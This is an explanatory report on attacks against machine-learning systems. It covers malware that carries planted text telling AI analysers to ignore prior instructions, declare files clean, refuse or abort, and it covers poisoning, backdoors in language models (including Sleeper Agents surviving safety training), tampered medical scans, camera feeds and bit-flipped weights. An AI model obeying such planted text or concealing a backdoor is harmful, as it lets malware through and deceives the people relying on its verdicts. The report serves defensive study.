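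Copying a comment takes almost no effort, so its spread shows only that attackers expect AI tools to read their files. That is a reasonable expectation, since IT Brew cites a 2026 survey by the security company Mimecast in which 55% of organisations used AI for threat detection and real-time monitoring, up from 46% a year earlier. Not all of that AI will be language models, though.

Check Point Research tested a different text, from a program uploaded to VirusTotal from the Netherlands in early June 2025. The program's author had named it Skynet. The text told the model to forget its previous instructions, act as a calculator and report that it had found no malware. When the researchers gave the code to o3 and to GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, both continued the analysis. The program looked unfinished, and it displayed the data it collected instead of sending them to anyone. The researchers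 tested only one clumsy text on two models, so the result doesn't show that better texts would also fail.

Attackers have since put similar text into packages that software developers download. ESET cites the security company StepSecurity, which found malicious Python packages containing instructions for any model to ignore the harmful code and report the package as clean.

### Refusals and false errors

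An attacker can also benefit if the model gives no verdict, and one way to cause this is to give it false signs that the analysis tool has broken down. In June 2026 the research group SentinelLabs described macOS.Gaslight, a program that steals data from Macs and gives an attacker remote access to them. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it contained 38 fake system messages that imitated an AI triage tool's internal messages. They described invented problems, such as memory errors, disk errors and repeated failures, to make an AI agent abort or refuse the analysis.

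Earlier samples had used a single block of text. A long series of failures may be more convincing than one, but it also gives a filter more to detect. Apple's malware scanner, XProtect, flagged the file despite the messages. The signature it matched belongs to a family that SentinelLabs associates with North Korean operators, which helped the researchers attribute the program to North Korea.

The other way is to provoke a refusal. AI companies train their models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with weapons. In August 2026 ESET reported that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned hacking group, had put a request for help building a nuclear weapon into a comment in a script. The group used the script in an attack on a target in Ukraine to install a program that delivers further malware. ESET calls the technique GuardBreaker and believes the group wanted an AI scanner to stop before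 it reached the malicious code. In other recent attacks, the group checked whether well-known analysis programs were running, which makes this explanation more likely.

Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* adds that the group usually targets transport and energy, and passes targets on to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. Experimenters are therefore no longer the only people using the technique.

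*Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes a similar case, in which forbidden text came at the start of a spyware file. Such text can disrupt a tool that feeds the beginning of a file to a model without clearly marking it as untrusted. It doesn't hide the malware from pattern searches or rules that look for harmful behaviour.

Whether a refusal helps the attacker depends on how the software around the model handles it. If the software blocks a file only when the model answers "malicious", a refusal releases the file, just as a harmless verdict would. If the software releases a file only when the model answers "harmless", a refusal holds the file back, and the attacker would have done better to leave the comment out.

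### Evidence buried in irrelevant text

Attackers can also hide malicious code among large amounts of irrelevant text, without giving the model any instructions. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. ESET mentions a JavaScript package whose main file repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code began, apparently to fill this window.

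Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a phrase takes 5 tokens, 40,000 repetitions take 200,000. If a tool passed on only the first 200,000 tokens, the model would receive none of the malicious code that followed the repetitions. It could then correctly classify the text it received as harmless.

A tool can avoid this by dividing the file into parts and examining each one, but longer files take more computation. Help Net Security's *A single malware file can outweigh an entire AI dataset* (2026) reports that a single program can exceed 40 gigabytes and that malware authors pad files to slow down inspection. Two steps that run one after the other can also be far apart in the file, so a model that processes one part at a time may miss how they work together.

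Irrelevant text can help an attacker even when the whole file fits in the model's context window. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* reports that a model has more trouble isolating a few malicious lines when they are surrounded by a large amount of harmless library code.

Senders of phishing emails use a similar method. In May 2026 the email security company Sublime Security described messages with large amounts of harmless text in type too small for a person to read. One contained a sportswear company's newsletter, and another a whole romance novel. Luke Wescott, who works on detection at Sublime, told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen different cases in one week, but that Sublime had not seen the trick work.

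Senders could still learn what works if they can tell which messages reach an inbox, as with the word padding used against early spam filters.

### How often planted text works

*Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a toolkit that Talos uses to find this kind of malware. CAIRN searches text and other data about files with up to 24 filters, one of which looks for text addressed to AI analysis systems. Between January 2025 and July 2026, Talos collected 84 samples containing such text, from four malware families.

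In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. *Making sure the checks get printed*, a Talos newsletter (Cadieux, 2026), gives the same figure for the techniques in general. Fetterman's full account limits it to the best ones, so typical planted text probably succeeds less often.

The figure is a share of test runs. It doesn't mean that 35% of the 84 samples would get past a security product, which normally applies other checks. The success rate also depends on the model and on how the tool presents the file to it, so it could be much higher or lower with a different model or tool.

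These tests show that planted text can change the outcome of an AI analysis. To prove that it has defeated a product in use, someone would have to show that the product released malware because of the text. Nobody appears to have named such a product for Gaslight or GuardBreaker. The purpose of the text in both is fairly clear from its wording, but its effect is unknown.

The number of samples is also a poor guide to the number of attacks. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 malware samples that involved AI in some way, including some that only imitated AI brands. Only 12 had appeared on computers protected by the security product that Unit 42 monitors. Nearly all the samples were prototypes, security tests or submissions from researchers. The collection covers much more than malware with planted text, but it suggests that many samples in public databases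 never reached a victim.

### Limiting what the text can do

Fetterman's main advice is to treat text inside a file as evidence and never as an instruction. A tool can mark the file's contents as untrusted and ask the model to report any instructions it finds there. It can also strip comments before the model reads a script, which would have removed the planted text in FRUITSHELL and GuardBreaker. But comments sometimes contain clues about a script's author or purpose, and stripping them would not have helped with Skynet, where the text was part of the program's data.

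In 2025 tests, adaptive attacks overcame most published defences against injected instructions. Operators should therefore assume that some planted text will work, and limit the damage by denying the model permission to release files or to run commands outside an isolated computer.

A refusal should never count as a clean verdict. ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026), a Japanese news report, relays ESET's advice that companies should know exactly what their tool inspects and what happens when it refuses or can't finish. ESET also advises that a missing answer should trigger further checks. The same rule makes sense for a file the model has read only in part. These checks take time, though, and an attacker can create more work by submitting many harmless files with forbidden text. ESET warns that attackers could also steer AI agents towards actions that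 need human review, and exploit the delay.

ESET advises against letting a single language model decide whether code is safe. Suppose three different models examine each file, and a planted text misleads each of them 35% of the time. If the results were independent, the text would mislead all three only

$$0.35^3 \approx 0.043,$$

or about 4% of the time. The true figure would probably be higher, because a text that works on one model may well work on another.

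Other kinds of check are more independent. A signature scanner, for example, doesn't follow written instructions. Juraj Janosik, who heads AI at ESET, told Help Net Security that some of these checks may also be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models. But these checks can fail too. Cadieux reports that MANTLEMAZE, one of the four families Talos studied, also exploits flawed drivers to disable security software on the victim's computer.

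A human reviewer who reads only the model's summary is a weak check. Help Net Security cites a study in which security professionals who used generative AI did no better than beginners who did not, and struggled to notice the tool's mistakes. Reviewers need to see the code or behaviour the model based its answer on.

### Planted text as a warning sign

The model can act on the text only if it can read it, so defenders can search for the text too. Cadieux recommends treating commands addressed to analysis systems as suspicious. If defenders do this well enough, planting the text makes malware easier to catch.

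Suppose a model normally catches a share $d$ of malicious files, and planted text turns a share $s$ of those detections into misses. If a separate rule recognises a share $r$ of the planted texts and blocks those files, the share of malware caught is

$$r + (1-r)\,d\,(1-s).$$

The table uses an invented detection rate of 90% for $d$ and Talos's 35% for $s$.

| Planted texts that the rule recognises | Malware caught |
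|---|---|
| None | 58.5% |
| 50% | 79.3% |
| 75% | 89.6% |
| 95% | 97.9% |

Without any planted text, the model would catch 90%, so the attacker in this example is better off leaving the text out once the rule recognises more than about 76% of such texts.

Recognising large numbers of these texts may be difficult. Fetterman argues that they are always detectable because they must be in plain text, but a search for known phrases finds only copies and close variants. Such a search would have found the nine scripts that reused FRUITSHELL's comment, but an attacker can express the same idea in different words or another language. Talos's collection can't show how often this kind of search fails, because Talos found samples partly by searching for such text. A second language model could look for the meaning instead of the exact words, but an attacker could try to mislead that model too.

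The rule also has to avoid false alarms, because security researchers keep examples of planted text and many software projects contain legitimate instructions for AI coding assistants. Searching for commands is also of little use when attackers bury the evidence in harmless text. The newsletter hidden in a phishing message, for example, contains no instructions to a model, so a filter has to look for other signs, such as type too small for a person to read.

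## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

The attacks described so far target models trained on untampered data. An attacker who can alter the training data can plant a backdoor, and the model will still pass every accuracy test that doesn't include the backdoor's trigger. Detectors now find many planted backdoors, but they can't show that a model has none.

### How a trigger gets into a model

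Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, trace backdoor attacks to BadNets, a 2017 study in which a simple visual mark made a classifier mislabel stop signs. Their work is the final report of TrojAI, a programme in which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, hired teams to find such backdoors. An attack on a road-sign classifier could work like this:

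1. The attacker takes a few training pictures of stop signs and adds a small yellow square to each.
2. The attacker labels these pictures "speed limit" and slips them into the training data.
3. The developer trains the model as usual. Ordinary stop signs still have the right label, so the model can fit both groups only by responding to the square.
4. Later, the attacker sticks a yellow square on a real stop sign.

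The TrojAI testers often also put the trigger on pictures of other classes and left those labels correct. The model then learned to respond to the trigger only when it appeared on pictures of the right class, a combination that is harder to find by chance.

An attacker can poison training data without mislabelling any files, so checking every label by hand would not reveal the attack. To plant backdoors in PDF malware detectors, the testers added a trigger to some of the harmless training files and kept the label "harmless". A detector trained on these files learns to treat the trigger as a sign that a file is harmless, and an attacker can then add the trigger to malware to help it evade detection.

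### Why a clean test set misses the trigger

Suppose a clean model and a backdoored one both label 96% of test pictures correctly. Because none of the pictures contains the yellow square, the backdoored model would get the same score whether it mislabels 99% of stop signs with the square or only 1%.

A larger test set hardly helps. If the trigger appears by chance in one picture in a billion, the probability that at least one of 10,000 test pictures contains it is

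$$1 - (1 - 10^{-9})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.00001.$$

Even then, one extra mistake would lower accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points and look like any other error. Testers also cannot try every trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ three-word phrases, which would take about four years to test at a million a second.

Poisoning that lowers overall accuracy is much easier to notice. If an attacker scrambles a fifth of the labels and accuracy falls from 96% to 80%, an ordinary test shows the damage. The developer loses time and perhaps the model, but is unlikely to deploy it without knowing about the problem.

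Targeted poisoning is as hard to notice as a backdoor. It makes the model wrong about one input, such as a photograph of one person, and needs no trigger. In 2018 *Poison Frogs!* showed that an attacker could do this with training pictures that all looked normal and had correct labels. But the attacker has to choose the input in advance, whereas a backdoor works on any suitable input the attacker can add the trigger to.

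### How much poison an attacker needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers used to measure the percentage, which suggested that larger models would be harder to attack. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

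The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Yiming Zhang and colleagues had poisoned 0.1% of the training text in their 2024 work. At that rate, poisoning the largest model would take about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the larger amount of clean text.

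They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Here the backdoor made Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

These results cover models of up to 13 billion weights and fairly simple behaviours. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives realistic safety training. They also studied only language models, so the number of poisoned examples needed to attack a tumour or road-sign classifier could be quite different. More ambitious backdoors may need more poisoned data. Reese and colleagues cite an attack on human feedback, the ratings used to train assistants. About 5% of the ratings had to be wrong to plant a phrase that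 unlocks any harmful answer.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

TrojAI began in 2020 and focused on cases where an organisation receives a finished model but not its training data, as many do. The testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from small malware classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion weights.

Teams received some of the models, and were told which had backdoors, so they could develop their detectors. They then sent their software to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran it offline on models it had withheld. The software had to estimate the probability that each model had a backdoor.

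A fair test was hard to build because a badly trained model also makes strange mistakes, and even a good one has adversarial examples. The testers therefore tried to make all the models accurate and reasonably robust. False alarms remained a major problem throughout the programme.

### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for traces of a backdoor in the stored weights without running the model. One method examines the last layer, which gives each class a score. If a trigger can make the model label any picture a "speed limit", that class has to cover a much wider range of inputs than the others, and it tends to have unusually large positive weights. The method adds up the weights for each class and looks for an outlier.

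Most of the teams' other methods calculated many statistics from the weights and trained a second classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones. This is fast, but it requires a collection of similar models already known to be clean or backdoored. It also works less well on large models, where an attacker can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes.

The order of a network's internal units is arbitrary, so two networks that behave alike can store their weights in different orders. Sorting the weights before comparing them raised one method's AUC from 54% to 87% on small networks that recognise digits. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

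### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. It uses the same kind of gradient search as an attacker designing a patch, but the defender runs it. For each possible target class $t$, a typical method solves

$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(\theta,\; (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p,\; t)\big] + \lambda \sum_i m_i .$$

The mask $m$ determines which parts of the picture $x$ the pattern $p$ covers. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication value by value. The first term is low when the patch makes the model answer $t$ on many pictures, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, is low when the patch is small. If nine classes each need a patch covering a fifth of the picture and a tenth class needs one covering only a fiftieth, that class is probably the target of a backdoor.

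The search can be slow because the defender doesn't know the target class. For models that locate several objects in a picture, existing methods averaged 50 hours per model, while the TrojAI limit was 10 minutes. A team led by Purdue University reduced this to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising candidates.

An attacker can also make the search for a trigger fail. TrojAI researchers designed an attack called GRASP that changes how the model responds to inputs close to the trigger, so following the gradient no longer leads to it. Some early defences against adversarial examples similarly hid the gradient from attackers.

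### Detector performance by domain

The table shows the highest AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in eight of the test rounds. They count some related methods as trigger inversion, such as the one for game-playing agents, which measures how the agent's choices respond to each input but doesn't reconstruct a trigger.

| Task of the tested models | Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
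|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | September 2022 | 99% | 86% |
| Locating objects in images | August 2022 | 96% | 96% |
| Locating objects, more varied data | February 2023 | 75% | 93% |
| Answering questions about a text | August 2023 | 97% | none listed |
| Steering an agent through a simple game | August 2023 | 95% | 100% |
| Detecting Android malware | November 2023 | 99% | 99% |
| Detecting network traffic from malware | February 2024 | 72% | 71% |
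| Generating text | April 2024 | none listed | 100% |

Neither approach was better everywhere, and both did poorly on network traffic. Reese and colleagues found that a detector built for one domain often failed in another, and that adapting it took a lot of work.

The perfect score for text generation is less impressive than it looks because the test set contained only 12 models, which had memorised their triggers and responses word for word. The best-performing method, BAIT, searched for the planted response instead of the trigger. It tried possible first words of that response and looked for a continuation to which the model gave a suspiciously high probability.

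The testers later trained language models to answer correctly and then advertise an invented product in new words each time, so there was no fixed sentence to find. Despite the perfect score, Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem.

Half of the test models had backdoors, so the scores can also make detectors look more reliable than they would be in everyday use. A detector with an AUC of 96% might catch about 90% of backdoored models while flagging about 10% of clean ones. If a company checked 1,000 models and 10 had backdoors, it would find 9 of them but also get 99 false alarms. The true share of backdoored models may be far below 1%. When researchers ran TrojAI's methods on models from public collections, they found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems.

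### Natural trojans

A model can develop a similar weakness without an attacker. If most training pictures of cows show grass, the model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans because someone who discovers one can use it like a planted trigger.

Natural trojans are patches that work as triggers even though nobody planted a backdoor. They make detection harder because a reconstructed patch may be either a natural trojan or a planted trigger. In models that locate objects, natural trojans can work more than half the time, while some reconstructions of planted triggers work only 50% to 70% of the time, so the success rate alone doesn't distinguish the two.

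A method called Ex-Ray compares the patch with the ordinary differences between two classes. Suppose a face classifier has to distinguish Alex from Brian, who differ only in their noses. A patch that makes Alex look like Brian by imitating Brian's nose exploits a real difference, so Ex-Ray treats it as natural. A patch that works in some other way is more likely to be a planted trigger. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one existing detector by 17% to 41%.

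The distinction between planted and natural trojans helps an investigator work out whether somebody tampered with the model. The model's owner should worry about both, since an attacker can also use a natural trojan to cause errors at will.

### What mitigation removed

Discarding every suspicious model would be expensive, so TrojAI later tested ways of repairing them. The testers scored each repair by its fidelity:

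$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{a_0 - a_1}{a_0} \times \frac{c_1}{c_0}.$$

Here $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the trigger's success rates before and after the repair, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are the model's accuracy on ordinary tasks before and after it. If a repair cuts the trigger's success from 90% to 30% and ordinary accuracy from 60% to 57%, its fidelity is $0.667 \times 0.95 \approx 0.63$, compared with 1 for a perfect repair.

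On language models, the best entry scored 0.52. An entry named after the example program that NIST gave the teams scored 0.45, so the specialised methods added little. The two lowest-scoring entries reduced the models' average marks on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, to 25% and 23%, which is no better than guessing. With the other entries, the average marks were between 52% and 59%.

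Repairs worked better on smaller models when the defender had reconstructed the trigger. One team used reconstructed triggers to cut the success rate of backdoors in text models from 98.7% to 5.8%. But defenders can measure this rate only for triggers they know about, and Reese and colleagues warn that others may remain. Repairing a model that never had a backdoor also makes it somewhat less accurate for no benefit.

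An operator can instead leave the model unchanged and check each input for a trigger. STRIP, an earlier method, overlays the incoming picture with other pictures. The model's label for an ordinary picture usually changes, but a picture with a strong trigger tends to keep the same label.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that someone who trains a model for a client can hide a backdoor from every efficient test. They described two ways to do this.

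The first method works against testers who can only query the model. It uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker takes a clean model and adds a check, which reads the last digits of the input's values as a message and its signature. If the signature is valid, the program changes the label. Otherwise it gives the clean model's answer. Changing the last digits of a picture's colour values makes no visible difference.

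A tester can expose this backdoor only by producing a valid signature without the key. If that meant guessing 128 bits, trying every possibility at a billion a second would take about $10^{22}$ years. But someone who read the program's code might notice the signature check.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the model's design, weights and training data. It applies to a type of model that takes many random measurements of each input and learns how to combine them. The attacker uses the agreed data and training algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers.

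Both proofs rest on widely believed but unproven cryptographic assumptions. The first assumes that secure digital signatures exist, and the second assumes that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard to solve. The second also covers only particular learning algorithms, not the deep networks typically used to interpret scans or road signs. The theorem rules out a detector that catches every possible backdoor, but detectors can still catch common ones, as TrojAI's did.

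An attacker who can only poison labelled data has fewer options. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that the attacker must teach the model to recognise the trigger from a certain number of labelled examples. A defender with the same number of examples can use the same training to get a model that recognises the trigger equally well. The attacker therefore cannot plant a trigger that is too complicated for such a defender to learn.

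Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret trigger rule was simple, the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule became successful together, but when the rule was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance. The defender also needs examples of inputs with the trigger, which may become available only after an attack. The result doesn't show how easily a defender can detect or remove the backdoor.

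### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A backdoor may be removable even if nobody can find it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, 2024) describes methods for removing a backdoor without searching for it. They use random self-reducibility, a property that lets the owner work out the answer for one input from the model's answers for random inputs.

A simple example shows the principle. Suppose each input $x$ is a string of bits, and its true label $f(x)$ is 1 if certain positions contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. For any random string $r$,

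$$f(x) = f(x \oplus r) \oplus f(r),$$

where $\oplus$ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The owner asks the model about $x \oplus r$ and $r$, then combines the two answers. Each of these strings is completely random on its own, so the attacker's trigger in $x$ has no effect.

If the model is wrong on 1% of random strings, the combined answer is wrong at most 2% of the time. Repeating the procedure with 15 random strings and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of error to less than one in a billion.

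The method works only because the true labels follow a suitable rule. Goldwasser's strongest result removes all backdoors if the true labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, which roughly means that a few odd-or-even rules like this one can approximate the labels. Methods that need less computation correct the answer for each input of interest instead of repairing the whole model. An attacker can't make the condition fail by changing the model, because it concerns the true labels. But there is no obvious reason why the labels of tumours or road signs should meet it.

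### Data sources and retraining

Developers can also try to keep out poisoned data by tracking data provenance, the record of where each item came from and who has changed it. Large image collections often consist of links to many websites, and some of those web addresses later expire. At a security conference in 2023, Will Pearce explained that an attacker could buy an expired address and serve altered pictures to everyone who downloads the collection.

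A developer can guard against this by storing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and rejecting files that no longer match. The check gives no protection if the attacker altered the picture before the developer recorded its hash.

Text from public websites is also vulnerable to poisoning. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of a typical training set. That is about 1,700 times the share that 250 documents made up in the training data of the largest model in Souly's experiment.

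One advantage of filtering over malware scanning is that false alarms do little harm. The largest model's training text was equivalent to about 155 million documents of the length used in the attack. Wrongly discarding 0.1% of them would lose 155,000 harmless documents, which the developer would hardly miss.

A filter that caught 60% of 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, which was too few to work in the experiment. But an attacker could plant 2,500, and the filter would have to catch 96% of them to leave 100. Some poisoned documents also contain very little that a filter could detect. Souly and colleagues mention a method by Wassim Bouaziz and others that teaches a model a response that never appears in the training text.

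If poisoned data gets through, training a new model from scratch on trusted data removes its effect, but requires repeating all of the training. Continuing to train the existing model on clean data takes less computation but is less reliable. Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that made a language model switch from English to German almost every time. The trigger's effect weakened slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps on clean text, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data.

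Other backdoors have lasted longer. The 2024 study *Sleeper Agents* reported that some survived safety training. Adversarial training sometimes taught the backdoored models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the harmful behaviour without removing it. Retraining on new outside data gives attackers another chance to poison it, as the experiments on malware drift detectors showed.

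## Malware in the computer that runs the model

A model's measured accuracy holds only if its input, weights and output are unaltered. Malware on the computer that runs the model can change any of them without exploiting a flaw in how the model recognises things. An intruder can make an accurate tumour detector produce a wrong report by editing the scan before the model reads it, changing the stored weights, or replacing "malignant" with "benign" in the output. Adversarial training and certificates offer little protection because they cover only small changes to the input.

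### Scans altered before diagnosis

Hospital scanners send images over an internal network to a central server, where radiologists and diagnostic software retrieve them. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) showed how malware could add or remove signs of lung cancer in images in transit.

Their software works on CT scans, which are three-dimensional X-ray images. It cuts out a small cube, blanks the middle and fills the gap with generated tissue that fits the surroundings. It adds cancer with a network trained on nodules (small growths) 10 to 16 mm across, and removes cancer with one trained on harmless nodules under 3 mm. The process takes milliseconds and needs no human help, so malware could finish it before a radiologist opens the scan.

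The researchers showed 70 tampered and 30 authentic scans to three radiologists, who had 2, 5 and 7 years of experience. In the first trial, which used 80 of the scans, the radiologists did not know about the tampering. The researchers also gave these scans to an AI screening model that had won a $1 million competition in 2017.

| Scans in the first trial | Wrong diagnoses by the three radiologists | Wrong diagnoses by the AI model |
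|---|---|---|
| 10 authentic, no cancer | 0 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| 10 authentic, with cancer | 1 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| 30 with cancer added | 89 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
| 30 with cancer removed | 81 of 90 | 26 of 30 |

The summary by Mirsky and colleagues reports slightly stronger results than the detailed counts. It says the radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added tumours and missed it in 94% of those with removed tumours, and that the AI model was wrong about every patient whose scan was altered. In the detailed counts, the radiologists' figure for missed cancers is 90%, and the model still found cancer in four of the altered scans.

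The AI model was right about all 20 authentic scans. It arguably classified most of the tampered ones correctly too, since a scan with an added tumour does show what looks like a tumour. The error is in the file, which no longer matches the patient, so a more robust classifier would give the same answer.

Warning the radiologists helped only a little. In the second trial, they knew about the attack and examined 20 scans, five of each kind. They still made the wrong diagnosis in 9 of 15 readings (60%) where tumours had been added and 13 of 15 (87%) where tumours had been removed. One radiologist noticed a pattern that revealed several fakes, so training might help against a particular forgery method. But the radiologists also suspected many authentic scans, and a doctor who often raises false alarms may stop reporting suspicions.

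The researchers also tried a cruder forgery, pasting tumours from other patients into ten scans. One radiologist identified all ten as fake, but also rejected three of ten authentic scans. The generated tissue was therefore important to the attack's success.

The radiologists thought a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and all of them needed some follow-up. A biopsy could reveal that an added tumour doesn't exist. A patient whose tumour has disappeared from the scan may get no further tests, so the error could go unnoticed for longer.

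### Reaching the scans in a working hospital

Mirsky and colleagues tested a hospital's radiology department, with its permission, to find out whether an attacker could get to the scans. They went in at night after cleaners had opened the doors, and took 30 seconds to connect a small hobbyist computer between the CT scanner's workstation and the network. They could then control the small computer wirelessly from a waiting room about 20 m away.

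Researchers scanned a medical dummy and found that the workstation sent the images over the network twice. One copy was unencrypted. The other used a protocol that normally encrypts data, but its contents were still readable. Within ten minutes, the device they used to intercept the images had also collected the passwords of more than 27 staff members.

The hospital's software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations worldwide, said its customers didn't encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice". Some older equipment could not handle encryption. Practice may have changed since 2019.

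The test showed that an intruder could intercept scans in one hospital. The radiologists, however, diagnosed scans that the researchers had taken from a public research collection and altered in advance. The study therefore did not follow an altered scan from the hospital network to a patient's diagnosis.

Software might be able to spot the forgeries. Solaiyappan and Wen (2021), in *Machine Learning Based Medical Image Deepfake Detection*, trained eight classifiers to separate tampered from authentic images. On whole slices of a scan, five deep networks were 43% to 61% accurate. Their accuracy rose to 95% to 99% when the researchers cropped each image around the known site and added rotated and shifted copies.

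A hospital wouldn't know where to crop, especially if malware had removed the tumour. The researchers also had only 106 tampered images, all from CT-GAN. Their results show that CT-GAN's forgeries contain detectable traces, but a different generator might leave different ones, so a hospital couldn't rely on such a detector against an attacker who used another generator.

### A camera feed altered at the right moment

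Malware can also alter a self-driving car's camera images after the cameras have recorded the road correctly. Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, designed malware called RoboTack to do this and tested it in simulation on Baidu's Apollo driving software.

One wrong picture seldom causes an accident, because Apollo tracks each object over many pictures and compares the camera data with data from other sensors. The tracker allows for small errors in each measured position, on the assumption that they are random and cancel out over time. RoboTack keeps its errors within the normal range but pushes them all in the same direction, so the object's estimated path drifts away from its real one.

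RoboTack attacks only when it predicts that doing so would make the car's safety margin dangerously small. This margin is the distance the car can travel without a collision minus the distance it needs to stop. The malware targets the nearest vehicle or pedestrian and can make it seem to leave the car's lane, enter the lane or disappear.

| Attack | Runs | Emergency braking | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
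| Pedestrian crossing the road seems to leave or disappear | 282 | 96% | 83% |
| Vehicle ahead seems to leave or disappear | 286 | 43% | 22% |
| Object beside the lane seems to enter it | 283 | 87% | not applicable |
| Random changes at random times | 131 | 2% | 0% |

Overall, RoboTack caused emergency braking in 75.2% of runs, and crashes in 52.6% of the runs designed to cause them. Hiding a pedestrian took as few as 14 consecutive video frames, or less than a second. Attacking a vehicle took at least 48 frames, or about three seconds.

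Good timing probably matters less than the comparison with random attacks suggests, because the random attacks took place in a different traffic scene. The simulator also stopped whenever objects came within 4 m of each other, so Jha and colleagues counted a safety margin below 4 m as a crash. Some of these crashes might have been near misses on a real road.

The study measures what an intruder could do after getting in, but not how hard it would be to get in. Jha and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the driving software and already controlled a camera feed with no encryption or signatures. They also assumed that the car protected its steering and brake commands from tampering. That protection didn't prevent the crashes, because the software had calculated the commands from a false picture.

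### One changed bit in the weights

An intruder who can write to a model's files can replace its weights, perhaps with a backdoored version. An attacker without that access may still be able to damage the weights by exploiting a physical weakness in computer memory.

AI models usually run on graphics processors, which have their own memory. This memory consists of rows of cells, each storing one bit, a 0 or a 1, as an electric charge. If a program rapidly reads one row many thousands of times, charge can leak from cells in neighbouring rows until a bit flips. This effect, called Rowhammer, can let a program change another program's data while accessing only its own.

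Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced the first such flips in the memory of a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000. They searched four sections of its memory for 30 hours each and found eight bits they could flip. They then ran image classifiers on the same card, placed the weights over a vulnerable bit and flipped it.

The effect of a flip depends on which part of the number it hits. A 16-bit weight has one bit for its sign $s$, five for an exponent $e$ between 0 and 31, and ten for a fraction $f$ between 0 and 1,023. Its value is normally

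$$(-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-15} \times \left(1 + \frac{f}{1024}\right).$$

A weight of 0.5 has $e = 14$, which is 01110 in binary, and $f = 0$. If the first bit of $e$ flips, $e$ becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes $2^{15} = 32{,}768$. Flipping the last bit of $f$ instead changes the weight only to about 0.5005.

The top exponent bit is 0 in almost every weight between −1 and 1, and changing it to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536. The damaged weight can then dominate the network's sum of weighted inputs, and the distorted result affects every later layer.

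For each bit, the table gives the lowest accuracy after a single flip in 50 attempts. Each attempt moved the weights so that the flip hit a different weight. The classifiers chose among 1,000 classes, so random guessing would score 0.1%.

| Classifier | Before the flip | Lowest after a flip in the top exponent bit | Lowest after a flip in a fraction bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
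| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.02% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.84% |

The attacker didn't need nearly 50 attempts, though reporting the worst of 50 could exaggerate the danger. With one of the vulnerable bits, the models had on average lost over 99% of their original accuracy after eight attempts. All 50 attempts took about half an hour per model.

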